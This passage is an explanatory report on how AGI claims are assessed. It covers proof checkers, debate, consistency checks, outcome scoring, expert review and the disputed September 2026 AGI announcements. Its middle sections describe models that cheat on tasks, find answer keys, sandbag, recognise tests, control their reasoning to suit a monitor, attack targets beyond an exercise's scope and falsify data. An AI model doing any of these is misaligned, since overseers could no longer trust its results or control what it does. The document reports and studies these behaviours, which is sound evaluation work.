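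- The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
- The theorem at the end of the proof is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's own kernel and several other checkers.

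Only the first check depended on people's understanding of the mathematics, and they did it before anyone had a proof to defend. That order is a good model for other assessments, because a developer who writes the formal statement after finding the proof may be tempted to write one that the proof happens to fit.

The Clay institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The force-free Navier–Stokes proof was in a weaker position in late November because it depended on a numerical certificate that its authors had not yet released.

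Even when a proof is valid, someone assessing the machine still has to ask how much of the work it did and how good the proof is. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then overtook him and supplied key steps. Lean checks these steps the same way whoever thought of them, so an assessor would need records of the collaboration. On the quality of proofs, the number theorist Frank Calegari said that a proof and an understanding of it had become "two quite different things". Proof checkers test only whether a proof is valid, but mathematicians also want it to explain why something is true and to give them ideas they can use elsewhere.

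Proof checkers can check mathematics and, as Lean was originally meant to do, software whose required behaviour someone can specify exactly. They can't check a diagnosis or a business plan, because nobody can state formally what would make either correct.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. They reasoned that a judge who could not find a mistake alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out. If one model claims that a 300-page contract lets a tenant leave early, the judge doesn't have to read the whole contract if the other model can quote the clause that forbids it. The method works only if lying is harder than exposing a lie.

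In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Both debaters could read the story, and a program marked whether their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time with debate and 60% of the time without help. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that better arguments helped the truthful side more.

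The set-up favoured debate, however, because the answer was somewhere in the text and the judge could trust the quotations. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in the same year, debate still beat a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But on tasks where the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

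Tests from 2025 gave similarly mixed results. Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that oversight by debate succeeded about 52% of the time when the system was 400 Elo points stronger than the judge, a gap at which the stronger player in chess takes about 91% of the points. They expected less success with larger gaps.

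A large study of persuasion gives reason to worry about human judges. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions by text message with either an AI or a human who was trying to change their minds. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional charity fundraisers also did worse than AI, both at changing opinions and at getting people to donate real money.

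The AI systems seemed to win by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. Listeners could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

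This is a problem for any assessor who lets a single model defend its own work. It is weaker evidence against debate, because nobody in these conversations argued for the other side, and an equally persuasive opponent could have attacked the false claims. The participants were also giving opinions on policy, where no answer was objectively correct, and they had no reason to check anything. Still, supporters of debate expect the truth to have an advantage, and much of that advantage will disappear if true and false claims sound equally good to the judges. Khan's judges had a program that verified quotations, and it may have mattered more than the arguments.

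When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and to messages of about 50 words, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. An organiser of AI debates could impose similar limits to give the judge time to check each claim before the next one.

Debate is most useful when a dispute comes down to something small enough for the judge to check, such as a clause in a contract, a line of code or one step in a calculation. It helps much less when the disagreement is about whether a poem is good, or when understanding the decisive point takes years of training.

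### Checking whether the answers fit together

A judge who doesn't know the correct answers can sometimes still prove that a system is wrong. If a system gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not passing, the two figures add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one must be off by 10 points or more. Someone who trusted both forecasts might pay 70p for a bet that returns £1 if the bill passes and 50p for one that returns £1 if it fails, spending £1.20 to get £1 back whatever happened.

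Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr applied this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) to three areas where the right answer is hard to determine. A chess program far stronger than any person gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, such as a position and its mirror image. GPT-4 predicted that a sporting record would get better, then worse, then better again, although a record can only improve. A model deciding on bail would release a defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's history.

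The chess result is the most relevant to AGI. Although no grandmaster could have given the correct evaluation, anyone could see that the program's two evaluations contradicted each other. People needed to know only the rule that connects the two evaluations, which is often much simpler than the evaluations themselves.

Consistency does not prove that a system is right. A forecaster can pass the first test perfectly without knowing anything about the events, by giving each event and its opposite a 50% chance. A system can also be wrong in the same way each time. In a follow-up published in 2025, however, Paleka and colleagues found that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate when checked against the outcomes. A consistency score might therefore serve as an early estimate of accuracy, at least when a model's answers are real attempts at forecasting. The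 connection could weaken if developers trained models for consistency itself.

These checks suit forecasts, valuations and decisions about similar cases, because people can state how the answers should relate to one another. A program can easily run thousands of them. A single essay or invention offers few such relations to check.

### Waiting for the outcome

A judge who cannot evaluate a prediction when it is made may be able to check it later against what happened. The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe.

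One outcome is very weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because an event with a probability of 80% fails to happen one time in five. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance, and one system always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 60%. The first scores better by an average of 0.01 per question, but luck causes much larger differences on individual questions. By the standards used for the Turing test trials, an assessor would need about 660 independent questions to detect the difference reliably. A program could collect that many short-term forecasts in weeks, but it would have to wait ten years to score forecasts about the next decade.

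A diagnosis that a later test confirms or refutes works in much the same way, but an assessor has to check which patients get the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer and a system flags 40 of them. If the hospital takes biopsies only from the patients the system flags, its records will show only those 40 cancers, and the system will seem to have caught 100% of cases instead of 80%. To find the other ten, someone has to follow up the patients the system cleared.

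Acting on a prediction can also make it harder to check. If a system warns that a patient is about to have a heart attack and doctors prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. To measure the system's accuracy, researchers could collect its predictions without showing them to doctors, but that may be unethical if the warnings are good. They could instead compare hospitals that use the system with hospitals that don't. This would measure how much the system helps patients, which is often more important than its accuracy.

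Outcomes are a good way to judge work that ends in a clear event soon enough to matter, such as a forecast, a diagnosis, a trading decision or an experiment with a predicted result. They are of little use for judging whether a research question was worth asking.

### Experts who have already worked on the problem

None of these remedies helps much with open-ended research, where part of the job is deciding what counts as a good answer. Scientists normally leave this to peer review, but reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that were accepted.

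In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used better-informed markers. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The agent could not look up the findings because they were not yet public. The researchers who wrote each original paper, and had spent months on the same question, then marked the agent's paper on the conference's scale from 1 to 6.

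They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors'. But they dropped these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a certain change in the data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind could work. Its marker called this conclusion a "huge leap". When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, they found many of the same faults.

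The agents also had AI reviewers, so we can compare machine and human marking of the same work. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the experts later found. However, it listed the fatal faults among many minor complaints, as if they mattered equally, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. It was also more generous than the experts, usually giving a "weak reject" where they saw no case for publication. An outside AI reviewer was even more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts.

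Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record as the AI reviewer, and the result does not show that the AI can recognise bad research. To find out whether it can tell good work from bad, researchers would have to give it good papers too, preferably without telling it which papers are good.

The human marks have weaknesses too. The markers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some leading members of their team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They published the reviews, and logs where they could, so that others can disagree. There were also only two papers, and developers have since released stronger models, so the result is better evidence about the markers than about what AI can do by the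 end of 2026. The markers did give specific reasons that others can check, such as hand-picked test cases and conclusions that went far beyond the experiments.

This kind of marking can be used for almost any work that has real experts, including work with no agreed right answer, but each review took days. AI reviewers could save some of that time by listing possible faults, as in the FrontierMath review, and leaving the expert to decide which are serious. Finding qualified markers is a harder problem. These markers were good because they had worked on the same question for longer than the agent had, and if a system makes progress on a question that no person has got anywhere with, no such markers will exist.

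## When the system under test distorts the result

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to read, spell and do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. Anyone could mark the answers by counting the taps. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a vet and a circus manager, found no sign of trickery.

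In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes experiments showing that the horse's answers came from the people around him. When Hans tapped out numbers written on cards, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner knew the number, but only 8% were right if nobody present knew it. In another experiment, two people each whispered a number in his ear and asked for the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right when neither person knew the other's number, and 29 of 31 when they knew the sums.

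Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he couldn't. Without meaning to, questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly at the right number, which stopped it. Hans was skilled at reading people, but nobody could tell that from his correct answers to arithmetic questions.

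Machines can also give right answers for the wrong reason. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) discusses Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still matched those choices when researchers removed the task's instructions or made them misleading, which suggests that it was not using the meaning of the instructions.

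*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed from the test itself that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research, and found the answer key. This took some skill at web research, but an answer obtained this way is a poor guide to how the model would do on a question without an answer key.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

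| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discards the attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest of the three figures for Sol puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The other two are far above 16 hours, where METR has too few tasks to measure reliably. METR does not consider any of the three robust.

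A smaller, invented case shows how one set of results can produce such different scores. Suppose a system attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the assessor discards the four attempts that involved cheating. Assessors could therefore report different rates even if they agreed about everything the system did.

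Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether someone could rely on the system, because a program that only appears to work is no use to them. But a system that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 30% may understate its ability. If the assessor had closed the loopholes and the other six attempts had still had the same results, the success rate would have been between 30% and 70%.

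Discarding the attempts assumes that the system would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. In Sol's case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR's usual rule is the easiest to defend for a claim that a system is AGI, because most definitions require the system to do certain tasks, and a system that copied the answer has not done the task. A safety regulator might reasonably pay more attention to the higher figures, since cheating may have hidden some of the system's abilities, and finding loopholes is itself an ability that can do harm. In either case, the judge should choose the rule before seeing the results and publish the results under the other rules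 too, as METR did.

Von Osten faced a similar choice and chose badly. He had first offered smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests the observers could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans was right in 72% of those tests, compared with 24% of the 25 in which he clearly had not seen anyone. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as ones in which Hans had seen nothing, which would raise Hans's success rate without visual cues to about 53% and suggest that he didn't need them.

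Pfungst solved the problem with bigger blinders, which left fewer doubtful cases. The equivalent for Sol would be to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so running the tasks with clearer instructions might show how much of the cheating came from unclear rules.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI. This was reasonable, but METR had to rely partly on the developer's evidence because its own test could not settle the question. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says the company's review did not change the conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

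### Models that recognise a test

Cheating can make a score too high, and deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, makes it too low. If a model could answer 80% of the questions on a benchmark but deliberately gets a quarter of those wrong, it scores 60%, the same as a model that can answer only 60%. Better marking would not help, because answers that are wrong on purpose are still wrong.

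OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says it is hard to tell from a model's actions alone whether it performed badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without alerting even monitors designed to detect this. This shows that the model can hide some of its ability when told to, but it doesn't show how often the model would do so on its own.

A model might underperform, or behave unusually well, because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They usually measure it by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for statements such as "this is probably a test". The table gives rates from OpenAI and, for Claude Opus 4.7, from *The Evaluation Differential*. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran three of the measurements.

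| Model and setting | Share of cases with stated awareness |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, second setting ("xhigh") | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, same setting ("xhigh") | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one alignment evaluation | About 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated coding work | 2.8% |
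| Several models, real coding work | 0.76% |

The figures for Astra range from under 10% to over 50%, so evaluation awareness depends on the test as well as the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how well models recognise tests and how recognisable each benchmark is. The last row of the table also shows that models occasionally mistake real work for a test.

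A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI therefore used a kind of Turing test as another check on how realistic its simulated coding work was. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol a real record of a coding task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. As with the Turing test, a result near 50% could mean either that the simulation is realistic or that the judge is poor at spotting differences.

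Evaluation awareness can make a large improvement hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. But Apollo thought that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because it had only three days for testing and the model's output so often mentioned being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

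The same paper cites evidence that the problem may be smaller than it looks. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. OpenAI's results for simulated coding work fit this. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without asking, than Sol did. When OpenAI left out cases in which either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. Stated awareness therefore cannot explain the improvement, although awareness that the models did not mention still could.

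A model may take more risks when it thinks that nothing is real, so an assessor can't assume that models behave worse outside a test. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked targets outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such targets in two of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real targets.

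Evaluation awareness matters less for tests of ability. If a model solves a hard problem without cheating, it has the ability to solve it, even if it detected the test. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have lacked the ability or deliberately underperformed. Such underperformance is therefore less worrying when someone claims that a system is AGI than when a developer claims that a system is too weak to be dangerous.

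### Looking at how the answer was produced

If right and wrong answers can both mislead, a judge might look at how the system reached them. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and another model, the monitor, can read these steps. OpenAI tests how much a monitor can learn from them by using tasks where it can check the monitor's verdict. For example, it adds a hint to a question, checks whether the hint changed the answer, and asks the monitor whether it did.

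By this measure, Astra's written reasoning was less informative than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter. The difference narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained on some tasks. A hint shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning justified them as if the hint had played no part.

Astra can also do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and in those cases a monitor can examine only its actions. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside text about something else. Written reasoning may therefore remain useful to monitors for problems that a model can't solve without it.

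The Voight-Kampff instrument works because suspects can't control their blushing. Written reasoning once had a similar advantage because models were bad at controlling it. OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, for example only in lower-case letters, and compared reasoning of similar length. GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. A model that can choose how its reasoning looks could, in principle, write it to suit the monitor.

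OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Auditing could get harder with new designs such as Astra's looped transformers, which can do more of their processing before writing anything. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several outside experts worry more that other companies will extend the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

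A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, are its closest equivalent to an involuntary reaction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. They could tell that the method worked because they had trained the difference into the model themselves. This is a sound check, but it does not show that the method would work on a difference that arose by accident and was unknown to the testers. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders often lack. Apollo did not even have access to Sol's written reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

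Richardson and colleagues would judge the process by what a system does over the course of a task. They argue that intelligence consists of the process of trying, failing and revising, and that a finished answer is only a trace of it. They list seven features that a judge could look for in both people and machines:

- making and revising several attempts;
- returning to a problem and building on earlier work;
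- tolerating uncertainty, and noticing when a question has no clear answer;
- changing course in response to the material;
- deciding which problems and approaches are worth pursuing;
- answering to other people's objections;
- being changed by the work, so that the next problem goes differently.

They call two systems weakly equivalent if their outputs match and strongly equivalent if these features match too. They propose measuring the features with "process audits". An assessor might ask a question that lacks the information needed to answer it, dispute a correct answer halfway through, or pose a similar problem weeks later.

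The proposal is theoretical, and Richardson and colleagues have not yet tested the seven features as a set. They cite a 2026 study by Rmus and colleagues, who gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and AI agents. Using measures of process, researchers could tell the two apart even on tasks where they performed equally well. Differences in process can therefore be measured, but a system that works differently from people does not necessarily lack intelligence. Under an audit, a system with a worse answer could also score higher than one that went straight to the right answer. Such a score is useful to someone who wants to know how a system works, but it would be a strange reason to deny that the system is AGI if AGI is defined by what a system can accomplish.

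Some of the audits change the task and observe what happens, which gives them a clear advantage over reading a model's reasoning. Pfungst exposed Clever Hans this way. He had no access to the horse's thoughts, but he could change what the questioner knew and what the horse could see.

### Whether people or machines notice more

People can look straight at a distortion and miss it. Observers who didn't know about the head movements never noticed them while watching Pfungst work with Hans, however closely they looked. Even observers who were watching for the movements missed them in 13 tests that Hans got right. People got better at seeing them with practice, but only after someone had worked out what to look for.

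Machines can examine far more material than people can. OpenAI's monitor classified Astra's and Sol's behaviour on 54,218 simulated coding tasks each, and flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. A person could read all 107 in a few days, but could not read more than 100,000 records to find them. However, the monitor flags only the kinds of behaviour it can detect.

People can find faults in a test that the score alone would not reveal, as OpenAI's reviews of its monitors' mistakes show. One test checked whether a monitor could tell if Astra had acted without the confirmation it needed. When people read the cases that the monitor had apparently missed, they found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the grader that supplied the reference answers. Sometimes the user had given approval in a later message that the monitor could not see, and sometimes the monitor and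 grader disagreed about which action needed approval. Without the review, the score would have suggested that Astra was hiding something.

The reviewers started with cases on which the monitor and the grader already disagreed, so this was not a fair comparison of people and machines. A case in which the monitor and the grader both missed the same distortion would have been left out. A better comparison would give people and monitors the same records, including some with planted distortions, and count how many distortions each found.

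An assessor needs those counts most when a system appears to behave perfectly. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far less misconduct, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

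## Who pronounces the verdict: the claims of September 2026

For several years, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI declared that AGI had arrived. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

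### A contract that had to define AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. Willison cites a December 2024 report by The Information about an unpublished 2023 agreement. It said AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

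Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, although lawyers can work with a sum of money more easily than with a phrase about human work. A narrow program could earn $100 billion if enough people bought it, and a generally intelligent one might never earn that much if rivals sold something similar cheaply. The definition also referred to the ability to generate profits, so someone might have had to predict them.

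The two companies later changed who would decide, and then made the decision unnecessary.

| Terms | Who decides whether AGI has arrived | What depends on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI declares it, and an independent expert panel verifies the declaration | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods |
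| From April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October, Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided. Its rights to research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would also stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20% of revenue. The terms therefore gave OpenAI a financial reason to want an early verdict that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft a reason to want a late one.

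An independent panel was a sensible answer to this conflict, but OpenAI did not announce who would sit on it, who would choose the members or what criteria they would use. In February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. If the reported profit definition still applied, the panel would have needed expertise in accounting as much as in AI.

The panel would also have started work only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. It could have protected Microsoft from a premature declaration, but the published terms gave it no power to act if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

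In April 2026 the companies replaced these terms. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison takes this phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies. So when OpenAI's president talked about AGI five months later, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right, and no panel had to check his statement.

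### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In the spring he had said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World.

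Brockman also now called AGI an "almost blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that this had not happened.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Huang said in the same post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. OpenAI's own launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI.

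Huang's post did not define AGI. He had declared AGI twice before, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). On one of those occasions, in March, he defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. His example was an app that becomes briefly popular and then "kind of dies away", and he put the chance of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero. His September claim lacked evidence even by this modest standard. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this remained hypothetical until somebody saw it happen.

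Accounts of Brockman's definition differ. The Next Web reports that he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", while a review by the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, found that he did not specify a particular definition. The phrase leaves much undefined. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) what the system must be smarter at and which tools it may use.

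### The games behind the claim

Brockman drew attention to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's puzzles with coloured squares. Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions. The test-taker has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game, although individual participants may not have solved them all. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If three people finished a level in 20, 30 and 70 actions, the baseline would be 30, and a system that needed 60 would be less efficient than the baseline.

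The benchmark counts actions because it is meant to measure how much experience a system needs to learn something new. A score based only on completion would not distinguish a system that learned a game from one that solved it by trying thousands of moves at random. Marking is the least controversial step in the case because a program can count the actions and check whether the test-taker completed the level, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer.

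The result still depends heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives twelve scores for the same model, one for each combination of two harnesses and six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
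| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Someone could truthfully report Astra's score as either 17.5% or 99.9%, depending on whether they wanted to make it look bad or good. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated. ARC Prize ran both tests, although some journalists wrote that the 99.9% came from OpenAI's own harness. However, the Provider Adapter does use features that OpenAI designed for its models.

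### Why the harness matters so much

The two harnesses differ in what the model retains. In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

OpenAI had already described the effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without its earlier reasoning, Sol had to interpret the game from scratch every turn. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost some of its earlier observations. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning, the model spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

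Astra benefited similarly. Across the games it solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it was about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter and used 49% fewer tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency, but it acknowledged that Astra had overtaken people by this measure.

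ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and 62.7% is the right figure for that purpose. The 99.9% score is more informative about what people can do with Astra, because the memory features are part of what OpenAI provides. It may also be the fairer comparison with the human players, who had no notepad but did not forget their reasoning after every move.

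ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. This requirement is reasonable, since a system with general abilities ought to be able to write itself adequate notes. But another assessor could reasonably set a different requirement.

A good harness may help other models as much. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in Strands' own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The comparison is fair only if both runs used the same games, and Strands has an interest in showing that its product works. But if the result holds up, a score near 100% doesn't distinguish Astra from a model that nobody launched as AGI.

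### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games cover a small part of what humans can learn. Their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, and each game has a definite goal. Someone learning to run a restaurant has none of these advantages, and may not know for months whether a decision was right.

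When the organisation launched the benchmark, it said that saturating it would not prove that a system was AGI. It kept to that position in September, although it called Astra's results a major milestone and a step change in what models can do. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet.

ARC Prize set this limit in advance, so no one can easily accuse it of changing the rules to deny OpenAI a victory. The limit also means no score on ARC-AGI-3, in either harness, could have established Brockman's claim.

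### The tests that nobody ran

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. The list, in the society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), includes Turing's imitation game, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test, *Levels of AGI*, and the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar home. It also covers robots, self-driving cars and automated scientific discovery.

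The society found that some proposed components of general intelligence had not been tested directly on Astra. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. Earlier results are useful evidence, but a new model can be worse than its predecessor at a particular task, especially if its developer trained it for different work.

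OpenAI had published scores for many other tests, and they were uneven. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are not comparable with one another because each benchmark has its own difficulty and scoring, but they show that Astra still failed a large share of the tasks on some tests in areas where OpenAI had presented it as the best model available.

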